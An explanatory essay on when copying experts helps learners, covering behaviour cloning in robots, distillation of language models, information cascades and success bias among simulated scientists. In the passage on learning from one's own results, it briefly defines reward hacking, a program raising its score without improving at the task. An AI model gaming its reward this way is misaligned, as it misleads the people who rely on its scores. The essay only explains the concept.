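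Practice can't reveal a hidden fact that leaves no trace. For example, the grower might pick his fruit early for one buyer and late for another, with nothing in the field to show which buyer placed the order. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that recordings can be useless in such cases unless the learner also knows something about the rewards, or about how common each hidden condition was when the expert was working. A newcomer could get the missing information by asking the grower who the fruit was for.

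### When errors grow and when they don't

By 2020, researchers had good reasons to expect cloning to fail in long tasks unless an expert stayed to help. Later work has complicated that view.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that lengthening a task doesn't have to do so much damage. The *T*²ε limit grows with the square of the number of steps only if ε stays the same. But if the same rule applies at every step, a longer demonstration contains more examples of that rule, so the learner may make fewer mistakes per step. Suppose the 100-step job grows to 200 steps and the chance of a mistake per step falls from 1% to 0.5%. A learner that never recovers still spends 37% of its time off course, so its loss doubles from 37 steps to 74. If the chance had stayed at 1%, the loss would have roughly tripled, to 114.

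Foster and colleagues proved that when an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, no method that consults him during training, including DAgger, can improve on cloning in every such task. The proof applies when the program can represent exactly what the expert does and trains with the logarithmic loss, a common measure that penalises a program heavily for giving a low probability to the action the expert chose.

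Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. When a simulated figure had to walk for longer, or a program had to play more of an Atari game, the learner fell no further behind the expert. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, longer strings did make the learner worse, but they also seemed to require a more complicated expert. In all these tests the learner had the same kind of network as the expert, so it could behave the same way. If a learner can't do what the expert does, the loss may again grow with the length of the task.

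Foster and colleagues also describe cases where help from the expert remains valuable. If the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a bad first move is easy to correct, a learner can give up on the first move and learn the correction instead. The learner needs the expert's help for this, because someone who only watches the expert never sees the correction.

Copying works less well when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. A program that chooses between a few buttons can match the expert exactly, but one that chooses an angle will nearly always be slightly off. The result then depends largely on whether small differences grow or shrink. A difference that grows by 10% at every step is 117 times as large after 50 steps and nearly 14,000 times as large after 100, while one that shrinks by 10% at every step practically disappears.

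*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even in a system where disturbances would die out by themselves. Recordings of the expert may fit two systems equally well, and the corrections that steady one may unsettle the other. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't be imitating the expert. In a simulated system that the researchers designed to be difficult, programs that did nothing or acted at random ended up closer to the right path than any of the learned ones.

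This worst-case result covers programs that respond smoothly to the current situation alone. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, but its performance did not suffer when it had to walk for longer. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning keeps errors under control if the demonstrations are varied enough. But where disturbances grow by themselves, as when someone balances a broom on a fingertip, they found tasks in which no method that learns only by watching the expert can stop errors from growing exponentially.

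One solution is to add small random changes to an expert's actions while he works, so that the recording shows how he gets back on course. This is a more systematic form of the early idea of steering the van off course on purpose. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that the method can prevent errors from growing exponentially without repeated rounds of questions, as long as the expert can recover from small disturbances. In one simulated running task, it did about as well as more complicated methods that involve several rounds.

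Most robots trained by cloning now use action chunking: the program chooses several actions at once and carries them out before choosing again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why this helps, even though the program responds to new images less often. The later actions in a chunk are based on an image from several steps ago, which shows the robot before its latest errors and so looks more like the images in the recordings.

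To test this, Lazzati and colleagues had programs choose one action at a time, but from an old image. On a set of 90 simulated tasks, these programs succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 89% for action chunking and 69% for programs that reacted to the current image. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the success rates were 52%, 75% and 28% respectively. The delay therefore explains only part of chunking's benefit on that task. They attribute much of the rest to the way chunking combines predictions made from images of different ages.

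Earlier images also help because people pause. A person opening a drawer may stop for a moment at the handle, and a program that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has waited.

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to the actions of simulated robots in twelve tasks and measured whether the errors grew or shrank. In most situations, the error changed too little or too irregularly to classify. In the rest, it grew more often than it shrank. Letting the program choose its next action again after every step rarely turned a growing error into one that clearly shrank. Goyal concludes that engineers should explicitly train robots to recover from errors instead of expecting them to learn this through imitation.

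### What carries over to people

All of these experiments trained machines, so applying them to a farmer is an analogy. The analogy is most convincing for correction during practice, because errors accumulate in the same way for anyone who doesn't notice his own mistakes. Suppose a newcomer has a 1% chance of going wrong at each of 100 steps, and stays off course until the grower next visits and corrects him.

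| Visits, evenly spaced | Steps off course |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| 1 | 22 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 5 |

The first visit saves 15 steps, while going from four visits to nine saves only about five. The grower has to visit the newcomer's field, since touring his own field again would show neither of them what the newcomer is doing wrong. If the grower also explains how to correct each mistake, the newcomer may need fewer visits next season. They could also practise on a neglected plot, much as the engineers steered the van off course. We can't tell from the robot experiments how much a person would gain from this.

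People also have abilities that a cloned program lacks. They work out what an action is for. The children who copied needless steps in opening a puzzle still mostly found an easier grip for its awkward handle, so they were not just reproducing movements. A newcomer who has seen a grower pull small weeds will probably realise that tall ones should be pulled too. He can ask why the grower waters one field and leaves another dry, instead of guessing about the soil. And if his plants turn yellow, he can stop and get help before going through the other steps.

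Engineers can give machines some of these abilities. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies programs that can give up partway through a task when conditions differ from those in training. People don't always notice that they have gone off course. Goyal assumes, without testing it, that a human demonstrator sees an error and corrects it. Errors are especially hard to notice when the damage appears late, as with the slow poisoning from badly prepared cassava. A newcomer will see within days that he has let the weeds grow, but if he waters too much, the roots may rot for weeks before the leaves change, so he should ask the grower to check the roots before then.

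## Deciding when to stop copying

A newcomer who has copied a good grower for several seasons, and has had help with his mistakes, will probably farm competently. He may also have stopped improving. Suppose a farmer earns

100 − (*x* − *b*)²

a season, where *x* is the number of rows he plants and *b* is the number he can look after best. The grower has three sons to help him, so his *b* is 20, and he earns 100 by planting 20 rows. The newcomer works alone, and his *b* is 16. If he had guessed and planted 8 rows, he would have earned 36. Copying the grower raises this to 84 in a single season. But he could earn 100 with 16 rows, and copying the grower more exactly will never lead him there.

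### Learning from one's own results

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, makes a general argument of this kind in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn rewards. Engineers often start with imitation, because a program that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. If imitation raises the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the program needs ten attempts on average to get its first reward instead of 1,000. After that, according to Wei, engineers generally avoid imitation, because the program's strengths differ from those of the people it imitated and it learns to use them best from its own attempts.

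Wei thinks the same is true of careers. He used to study how other people had succeeded and try to copy them, with mixed results. A colleague could get away with bold, untested changes because he had written the code, and Wei hadn't. Wei did better when he relied on things he enjoyed more than most researchers do, such as reading large amounts of data and testing the parts of a system one at a time. This is Wei's account of his own success, so it deserves the same caution as any other successful person's.

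His advice also depends on the feedback a learner can get. If the newcomer tries 19 rows instead of 20, his average earnings will rise from 84 to 91. If luck makes the earnings from each harvest vary with a standard deviation of 20, he needs sixteen harvests of each to have an 84% chance of seeing which is better. With one plot of each a year, that takes sixteen years. A baker comparing two oven temperatures with the same numbers needs sixteen days if he bakes one batch at each temperature every day. The farmer can save time by taking a bigger step. Comparing 20 rows with 16 takes about three harvests of each, because average earnings differ by 16 instead of 7.

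The feedback must also measure the right thing. A farmer who judges his trials by the weight of the fruit may end up with heavy, watery pineapples that the exporter rejects. Engineers call it reward hacking when a program raises its score without getting better at the task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's language model R1-Zero, which learned to reason through its own trials, depended heavily on a reliable reward. On AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems, and R1, whose training also included worked examples, solved 79.8%. On a test of following instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6 and R1 scored 83.3. R1's training differed in other ways too, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. But the paper recommends learning from examples for tasks such as creative writing, where it is hard to define a reliable reward.

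Some trials cost too much whatever they might teach, such as leaving out the steps that remove poison from cassava.

### Copying first and trying later

Wei's advice is partly about order. *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* (Chisausky, Daras and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of order in a simulation. Each forager inherited a small neural network from its parent and used it to guess the quality of food from a cue such as colour. The forager could adjust the network during a learning period early in life, but the longer it spent learning, the less time it had to feed. The relationship between the cue and food quality changed from time to time.

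Foragers could learn from their elders in two ways. Under "guidance", an older forager pointed out a food that it rated highly, and the learner then discovered the food's true quality. Under "instruction", the learner received only the older forager's estimate. Guidance evolved in a wide range of conditions, mostly in combination with individual learning. Instruction did not evolve in any condition when foragers mixed it with their own trials in random order. This was still true when they learned from more successful elders, and when instruction was ten times as fast.

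Instruction lasted only when the order of instruction and learners' own trials could evolve too. Instruction then nearly always came first and took up about a quarter of the learning period. The later trials, which Chisausky and colleagues call a "reality check", corrected the elders' mistakes and any knowledge that had become outdated since the elders learned it.

Even so, foragers that copied first did only marginally better than those that never copied, and many populations ended up with no copying at all. About twenty trials were enough to learn this task well, so a head start from copying may not have helped much. The simulation is better evidence about whether to copy or try first than about how much copying helps.

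### Surpassing the people one copies

A copier can sometimes outperform everyone they copy without running any trials. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways this can happen. Wei writes that he would never have surpassed the people he imitated, because they were using strengths he lacked. That is plausible for someone who copies one person's whole way of working.

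One way a copier can do better than the people he copies is by filtering out their random mistakes. Suppose five growers each judge correctly 70% of the time whether a fruit is ready to pick, and their mistakes are independent. A newcomer who copies one of them at random each time will be right 70% of the time. If he follows the majority, he will be right 84% of the time. He can even surpass a single grower whose mistakes are random, by learning what that grower usually does with each kind of fruit and doing it every time.

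A copier can also do better than the people it copies by combining specialists. Say one grower is right about soil 90% of the time and about pests 60% of the time, while another is the reverse. If both subjects come up equally often, each grower is right 75% of the time. A newcomer who follows the first on soil and the second on pests will be right 90% of the time, but he needs to know who is good at what. A language model can often learn this from its training text, because people tend to write about what they know. But a model that imitates the people who write most about a subject will give worse answers than the average person if those people know least, as with conspiracy theories.

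Cunningham's other three mechanisms are more speculative. A copier can interpolate, for example by working out how to farm a slightly damp field from one grower who knows dry fields and another who knows wet ones. His expectations may differ from the demonstrators', so he may notice a pattern in their records that they missed. Or he can use tacit knowledge, which people rely on but can't put into words. For example, a program that learns to predict which summaries people will like can search for better ones than they would write themselves.

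The newcomer who follows the specialists is right more often than either grower. But if the growers' mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 96% of the time, so the newcomer is still right less often than someone who always picked the better of their two answers. Cunningham thinks that doing better than that would take one of the three more speculative mechanisms.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed the effect of removing noise in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained programs to predict the next move in games from a public website, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and results but not the rules. Programs trained on players rated up to 1000 and programs trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. On this scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95%.

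The programs played better than the players they copied only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a program nearly always choose the move it considers most likely. Zhang and colleagues proved that if all members of a group face the same situations equally often, a program that reproduces their choices in the original proportions, including mistakes, can't do better than the best member. At a low temperature, the program plays the move most of the players would have played, which leaves out individual blunders. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

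A third program, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players' choices are too alike. Weak players blunder in many different ways, so a majority vote removes their blunders, but it can't remove a mistake that most players share. Stronger players' moves did vary less in the positions the researchers could compare. The explanation is still tentative because it rests on only three programs.

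A later experiment shows that the same mechanism can work even when each expert is wrong about most facts, if their mistakes are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts about a fictional world. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and had a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. If 50 of the experts had learned the same false belief from one textbook, the model would have learned it too.

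In both experiments, the copiers recovered knowledge that was already in the group. Zhang and colleagues point out that their result is not evidence that a program can find solutions no human expert could.

### Language models that copy stronger ones

Developers often train a language model (the "student") on the output of a stronger one (the "teacher"), which is called distillation. In 2023, many people believed that cheap copies of ChatGPT had almost caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built such copies for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and asked online workers to compare the copies' answers with ChatGPT's. The workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equally good or better.

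On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the copies did no better than before the copying, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. Training them on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help, but starting from a more capable model did. But when Gudibande and colleagues trained a copy only on ChatGPT's answers to one type of factual question, it came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type.

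Results improved greatly when students copied long worked reasoning. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, while a model with the same starting point that learned from its own trials solved 47.0%. A worked solution can show how the teacher checks a step or abandons a bad approach, which a short answer leaves out. But the students of 2025 also started out more capable than those of 2023, so the worked reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

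Copying's advantage over learning from one's own trials is not always so large. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, in which copying gave an average score of 60.7 and learning from own trials gave 58.9. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), models attempted each problem many times. A model trained to copy R1 could solve a wider range of problems than the model it started from, whereas the model trained by reinforcement learning could solve only problems that its starting model could already solve.

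These comparisons suggest that a learner who is far behind an available demonstrator may gain more from copying than from trials. But the students were still behind their teacher when training ended. Wei's advice is for learners who want to get further than those students did.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had learned by copying R1 and then improved through trial and error, and they made it copy again. This student wrote its own solutions and a teacher graded every word, much as the expert corrects the learner in DAgger. They tried this with two teachers, an earlier version of the student and a larger model that scored slightly higher than the student. With both, the student fell back to roughly the level it had reached before its trial and error.

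Li and colleagues conclude that the larger teacher scored higher but had nothing new to teach, because it came from the same family as the student's earlier version and had learned in the same way. Teachers that had improved through their own trials helped students much more. So a learner that has found a better method can lose it by copying a demonstrator again, even one with better results. People face less of this risk because they can borrow one idea without letting someone correct every word.

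### When the demonstrator is too far ahead

A student may also learn little from a teacher whose reasoning it can't follow. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of different sizes on either long, complex reasoning or short solutions. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests for students from one model family.

| Student's parameters (billions) | Copied long reasoning | Copied short solutions |
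|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The three smallest student models did better copying short solutions, while the larger ones did better copying long reasoning. The student with 3 billion parameters scored 45.9 when it copied a mixture of one part long reasoning to four parts short solutions, which was higher than its score with either alone.

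Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found a problem with this comparison. They tested the students before any copying and saw that copying had usually made them worse, so the experiment had mostly measured which material did less harm. They then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. Copying helped on most of these. When one teacher was much better than another, its students did as well or better, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions. They mostly ran each test once, on small sets of questions, so the results for single tasks are uncertain.

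Other recent work finds that the best performer is not always the best teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), some of the largest teacher models often produced worse students than a much smaller one, and neither size nor model family provided a simple rule for choosing a teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective, and the most effective teacher's reasoning was more advanced than the student's but still within its reach. That fits Henderson's advice to copy people who are only slightly ahead.

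A gap in ability can also mean that a student learns only part of a skill. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports that small students fail to learn when to end their answers. The teacher stops when it has finished a derivation, and a small student rarely finishes one.

### Whether a copier can learn how to learn

A demonstrator's ability to keep improving may be harder to copy than anything the demonstrator currently does. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that, in practice, machines can't acquire this ability by imitation. He imagines one program learning the video game Breakout from scratch while a second watches and practises predicting the first one's next move. Engineers then freeze the second program's weights, the parameters that store what it has learned.

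The imitator may play as well as the first program did by the end. But the first program could keep finding better strategies, because it changes its weights as it plays. The imitator's weights are fixed, so it would have to work out in its temporary activity what millions of such changes would lead to. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but he argues that in reality the only way to find out is to run the millions of steps, and a program that does so is learning for itself. He thinks a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning well enough to continue it through years of building a new field.

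Several readers replied that a language model can write notes to itself, so it isn't limited to what a fixed network can work out in one go. Byrnes compares this to giving a linear algebra textbook to someone who has never heard of a matrix. A person's brain changes as she studies, so the book gradually makes sense, but a model with fixed weights starts afresh every time it reads its notes. One reader answered that training could teach models to write notes they can understand, and that a lot of useful research needs few entirely new concepts. Byrnes suggests training a model on text with no linear algebra in it and then giving it the textbooks as a test, but nobody had done this when he wrote.

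Others thought Byrnes was blaming imitation for a limit of the transformer, the network design used in most language models. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps in sequence for each word. A network with a large memory that it updates as it goes might imitate learning, but Byrnes doubts that engineers could train one to do this on a useful scale. One reader reported training a small network with such a memory to imitate a standard rule for the multi-armed bandit problem over 50 rounds. The network kept learning successfully until round 100. This counts against the broadest version of Byrnes's claim, but the rule needs little more than counts and averages.

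Readers also cited research on programs trained on records of other programs' progress. Byrnes replied that none of it showed an imitator discovering better strategies than it had seen. One reader offered a graph as a counterexample but then admitted misreading it. A system could retrain itself regularly on its own work, which Byrnes would count as continual learning, but he would credit the retraining rather than the imitation. Developers also train current language models on the models' own trials, so what those models achieve doesn't settle a claim about imitation alone.

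### Signs that copying has stopped paying

A copier should start to doubt copying when doing it more closely no longer improves his results. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows that a student can match its teacher more closely without getting closer to the truth. In the example with the rows, a newcomer who moves from 19 rows to 20 becomes more like the grower but earns 7 less. He may, however, be copying the wrong thing, like the copies of ChatGPT that imitated only general conversation. Before he gives up on copying, he should try asking for the grower's reasons or watching someone whose methods are easier for him to follow.

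Where a newcomer fails also matters. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) describes a test in which the teacher and the student each attempt every problem eight times before any copying starts. The newcomer could compare himself with the grower in the same way, job by job. If the grower can graft a plant and he never can, he should watch the grower do it. If he sometimes succeeds, but less often than the grower, he needs someone to correct him. If he does at least as well, or they both fail, he has little to gain from copying the grower at that job. When his only remaining failures are on problems the grower has never faced, such as a new pest, he will have to experiment or find someone else to copy.

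For a farmer who has been copying another grower, experimenting makes most sense where he can get quick, reliable feedback of his own at little expense. Some jobs will allow this long before others, so he doesn't have to stop copying all at once. He can vary the number of rows while still following the grower's rules for storing pesticide, where a mistake could poison someone. He should also keep using the copied method on one plot. If his own method earns less than that plot over several seasons, he can go back to the grower's.

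## How copying the successful makes a group's beliefs alike

Even a farmer who copies well, corrects his mistakes and stops copying at the right time may leave his village knowing less than it could. His neighbours look at his field when they decide what to plant. If he has copied someone else, they learn nothing new from his crop, but it looks like another farmer's independent judgement.

Copied beliefs also share their errors, and pooling opinions can't remove a mistake that most people share, as in the chess example. Suppose several farmers each estimate how much fertiliser pineapple needs. When all the estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two farmers have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is only as accurate as the average of

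*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve farmers are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two.

### How an information cascade starts

Two 1992 papers showed that a whole group can settle on the wrong choice even when everyone in it reasons correctly. One was by Abhijit Banerjee, and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research that followed.

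In the simplest model, people choose one after another. Suppose farmers are choosing between pineapple and maize. One crop pays better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Every farmer has some private evidence, such as a small trial in his garden, that points to the better crop with probability 2/3. He can see what earlier farmers planted but not what evidence they had.

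Suppose pineapple is in fact better. The first farmer has only his own evidence, so he plants pineapple with probability 2/3. The second can work out the first farmer's evidence from his crop. If his own evidence agrees, he plants the same crop. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chance that both plant pineapple is therefore

2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9,

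and the chance that both plant maize is

1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.

In the remaining 2/9 of villages they plant different crops.

Suppose the third farmer sees two fields of pineapple. This happens in 5/9 of cases if pineapple is the better crop and in 2/9 if maize is, so he puts the odds at 5 to 2 in favour of pineapple. If his own evidence favours maize, it halves those odds to 5 to 4, but pineapple is still the better bet, with a probability of 56%. He will therefore plant pineapple whatever his own evidence suggests, which makes this an information cascade. The fourth farmer learns nothing from the third farmer's choice, so he faces the same odds of 5 to 2 and also plants pineapple, as does everyone after him.

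If the first two farmers plant different crops, their evidence must have conflicted, so the third ignores their choices and relies on his own evidence, as the first did. The same thing can happen with the next pair, but after ten farmers have chosen, only about one village in 2,000 still has no cascade. Cascades on the right and wrong crops start in the ratio 5 to 2, so 2/7 of villages, or about 29%, end up growing the wrong crop, however many farmers there are.

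The farmers would do much better if they each wrote down what their own evidence suggested and the village held a vote.

| Number of farmers | Chance that the last one to choose is right | Chance that a majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| 11 | 71.4% | 87.8% |
| 21 | 71.4% | 94.4% |
| 101 | 71.4% | over 99.9% |

A farmer at the end of a long line is right 71.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% if he had only his own evidence. Knowing everyone's evidence would make him practically certain, so his gain is one seventh of what it could be. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this fraction always stays below one half, even when private evidence is very accurate.

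Each farmer in the line is choosing sensibly. If two neighbours have planted pineapple and a farmer's own evidence points to maize, he would be right only 44% of the time by following that evidence. He does better by planting pineapple, but the farmers behind him then can't tell from his choice what his evidence was.

A village's crop can also depend on the order in which evidence arrives. If the first two farmers have evidence for pineapple and the next two for maize, everyone plants pineapple, but everyone would plant maize if the order were reversed. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment in which people in separate online music markets could see what earlier listeners had downloaded. Different songs often became popular in different markets. The review also mentions patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the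 queue had done so.

### What breaks a cascade

A cascade is easy to break because it rests on very little evidence. Suppose a hundred farmers have planted pineapple, and then an agricultural college publishes a trial that favours maize and is as reliable as one farmer's private evidence. The odds in favour of pineapple fall from 5:2 to 5:4. If the next farmer's own evidence also favours maize, the odds fall to 5:8, and he plants maize.

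A farmer with better evidence than the others can have the same effect. If his evidence is right more than 5/7 of the time, he will follow it instead of the crowd, and neighbours who know how good his evidence is will learn from his choice. Doubt about whether conditions have changed sometimes has this effect too. Once farmers think there is more than a one in nine chance that which crop is better has changed, the next farmer to choose goes back to using his own evidence, even if nothing has changed.

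No cascade starts if farmers tell each other what they have seen as well as what they decided, because the evidence then keeps adding up until nearly everyone knows the right crop. Finer choices can also help, because a farmer who divides his field according to how sure he is reveals much more than one who must choose a single crop. But finer choices don't help when a near miss is worth nothing, since each person then does best by matching somebody else's choice exactly.

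People who trust themselves too much can help the group. Suppose everyone knows that when the second farmer's evidence conflicts with the first farmer's choice, he follows his own evidence instead of tossing a coin. He is right as often as before, but the others can now always tell from his crop what his evidence was. The share of villages that end up with the right crop rises from 71% to 76%.

A group can do worse when its first member is better informed than the rest. If the first farmer's evidence is right 70% of the time and everyone else's 67%, the second farmer will defer to the first whatever his own evidence suggests, and so will all the others. The whole village is then right 70% of the time, slightly less often than if the first farmer had known no more than the rest. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority,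 which stopped junior judges from following senior ones.

### Counting the same evidence many times

The farmers in this model know that a cascade is weak evidence. After seeing a hundred fields of pineapple, they are only 71% sure that pineapple is the better crop. A real newcomer might take the hundred fields as a hundred separate judgements and feel certain.

In *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, Eyster and Rabin (2013) accept that copying can be rational. They object to copying many people who learned from the same source as if their views were independent. They argue that this mistake is much more harmful than an ordinary cascade, because it makes people so certain that they ignore even strong evidence against their beliefs.

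For example, suppose three farmers try pineapple separately, and each says he is 60% sure that it is better than maize. The next season, three more farmers hear this, run their own separate trials and also say they are 60% sure. A newcomer who hears all six should put the probability that pineapple is better at only 23%. If everyone started at 50%, the first three reports would have made the later farmers 77% sure, so each of their own trials must have favoured maize. The newcomer might instead treat the six opinions as independent and conclude that the probability is 92%.

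Being 60% sure means odds of 3 to 2, and the odds from three independent opinions of this strength multiply to 27 to 8, or 77%. Each farmer in the second group should therefore have been 77% sure before running his own trial. He ended at 60%, so his trial must have counted against pineapple. Three such results outweigh the three favourable ones from the first group, so the newcomer should believe the opposite of what all six farmers told him.

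Eyster and Rabin call it "anti-imitation" when a person's belief moves away from another's in this way. They prove that in a wide range of situations, a rational person must either anti-imitate or copy at most one of several people who share a source. Economists had mostly studied an exception, a single line in which everyone sees everyone before them. If people in the line can express exactly how sure they are, a newcomer needs to copy only the last person, whose opinion already takes all the others into account.

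Without this correction, old evidence can outweigh new evidence. Suppose two farmers choose each season, and each adds up the opinions of the previous season's two farmers and his own evidence. In the third season, each farmer counts the first season's evidence twice, because both of the farmers he listens to have included it. In the fourth he counts it four times, and in the eleventh 512 times, while he counts the previous season's new evidence only once. If bad luck misled the first farmers, better evidence may never outweigh theirs. Eyster and Rabin prove that when everyone overcounts and nobody corrects for it, the group always has some chance of becoming completely certain of the wrong answer.

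One example is mercury, which was the main treatment for syphilis for some 400 years. In a model of how doctors copy each other, a good medicine cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. Doctors see which medicines earlier doctors used but not how the patients did. One recovery is evidence for a medicine, and six failures are enough to cancel it out. If one doctor has a success and 31 others then adopt the medicine, a rational newcomer should still give it up after six failures of her own, because the 31 may only have been copying. A doctor who assumed that each of the 32 had seen a separate recovery would need about 188 failures in a row to give it up. When most medicines are bad and each doctor sees few patients, doctors who count copied choices as separate evidence almost always settle on a bad medicine.

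The model explains how doctors could have been wrong for so long, but it can't show that this is what happened with mercury. Eyster and Rabin concede that even now it is hard to tell whether mercury did more harm than good. But some military doctors, who kept the best records of their time, noticed that patients did better with little or no treatment.

*An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) tested whether people overcount. Each participant received a private number and was asked for the sum of their own number and the numbers of everyone who had gone before. Participants could see earlier answers but not the private numbers behind them. When they went one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the last answer, and 75% did so. They earned 76% of the maximum, slightly more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

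The task became much harder when four people answered at once. Each second-round answer already included all four numbers from the first round, so a person in the third round had to add up the second-round answers, subtract three times the total of the first-round answers, and then add her own number. About 35% of participants subtracted this way in the third round, and about 10% did in later rounds. Most games ended with answers ten times too far from zero, and on average people would have earned more by ignoring everyone else and entering their own number.

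This was an arithmetic puzzle, and people may be better at spotting overlap in ordinary conversation. *Treasure Hunt*, a field experiment in which people passed on information by talking, found results consistent with people keeping track of where information came from and so not counting it twice. But the information travelled at most two steps from its source, and remembering where a neighbour heard something is much easier than tracing a belief through hundreds of doctors. A newcomer can reduce the problem by asking each farmer what he has seen on his own land and counting those answers instead of the fields.

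### Scientists who adopt successful theories

So far the copiers have seen only what others chose. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, tested whether also seeing how well each choice is doing protects them from error. They used simulations of science, where a theory can fit all the data collected so far and still be wrong.

The simulated world has between three and eight variables, which follow regular patterns in some regions and are only noise elsewhere. Between 20 and 200 scientists run 2,500 experiments in total over 300 rounds. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network meant to summarise the patterns in the data. The scientists exchange data, and sometimes one copies part of another's theory to replace part of their own. Scientists are more likely to copy if their theories fit the data badly, and more likely to be copied if their theories fit well. Success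 bias is the strength of these tendencies. When it is very weak, scientists copy almost at random.

Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations, each with randomly chosen settings. They measured the perceived success of each scientist's theory by how well it fitted the data the scientists had collected. This was the only measure of success the scientists could see. They measured the theory's actual success by how well it predicted new points from the part of the world that scientist's community was studying.

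Theories looked better than they were even when nobody copied anyone. The gap between apparent and actual quality grew as the world became more complex and was larger when success bias was strong. The table shows how success bias correlated with the quality of theories across the simulations.

| Quality of theories | Correlation with success bias |
|---|---|
| Perceived, on average | .17 |
| Actual, on average | −.05 |
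| Actual, worst quarter | .36 |
| Actual, best quarter | −.57 |

Copying successful theories made the average theory look better but barely changed its actual quality. Success bias accounts for about 0.3% of the differences in actual quality between simulations (a correlation of −.05). This small average effect combines two larger effects in opposite directions. The worst theories improved because scientists dropped them for something better. In communities with strong success bias, the median error of the worst quarter was about a third lower than in communities with none. But the best theories got worse, and success bias accounts for about a third of the differences in their quality between simulations.

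Louis and Dubova attribute the loss at the top mainly to a fall in variety. In the quarter of simulations with the strongest success bias, the predictions of scientists studying the same part of the world differed only about 25% as much as in the quarter with the weakest. The networks' internal settings differed almost as much as under weak bias, but networks with quite different settings can make nearly the same predictions. When everyone adopts parts of the same leading theory, few people work on alternatives that might turn out to be better.

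The scientists also sometimes copied the wrong theories. A larger network can overfit, which means it memorises the noise in its data, so it fits that data very well but predicts new data badly. With the largest networks, the scientists whom others copied most were no better than average. But poor judgement wasn't the only problem. Even in success-biased communities that were good at recognising the better theories, the best quarter had a median error 29% higher than in communities without success bias.

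Louis and Dubova then asked what would happen if scientists chose their habits to make their theories look as successful as possible. In each of six simulated worlds, a search program adjusted the success bias, the size of the networks, how often scientists interacted, and how strongly they preferred members of their own community. It settled on strong success bias and the largest networks allowed. Compared with randomly chosen settings, these ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success.

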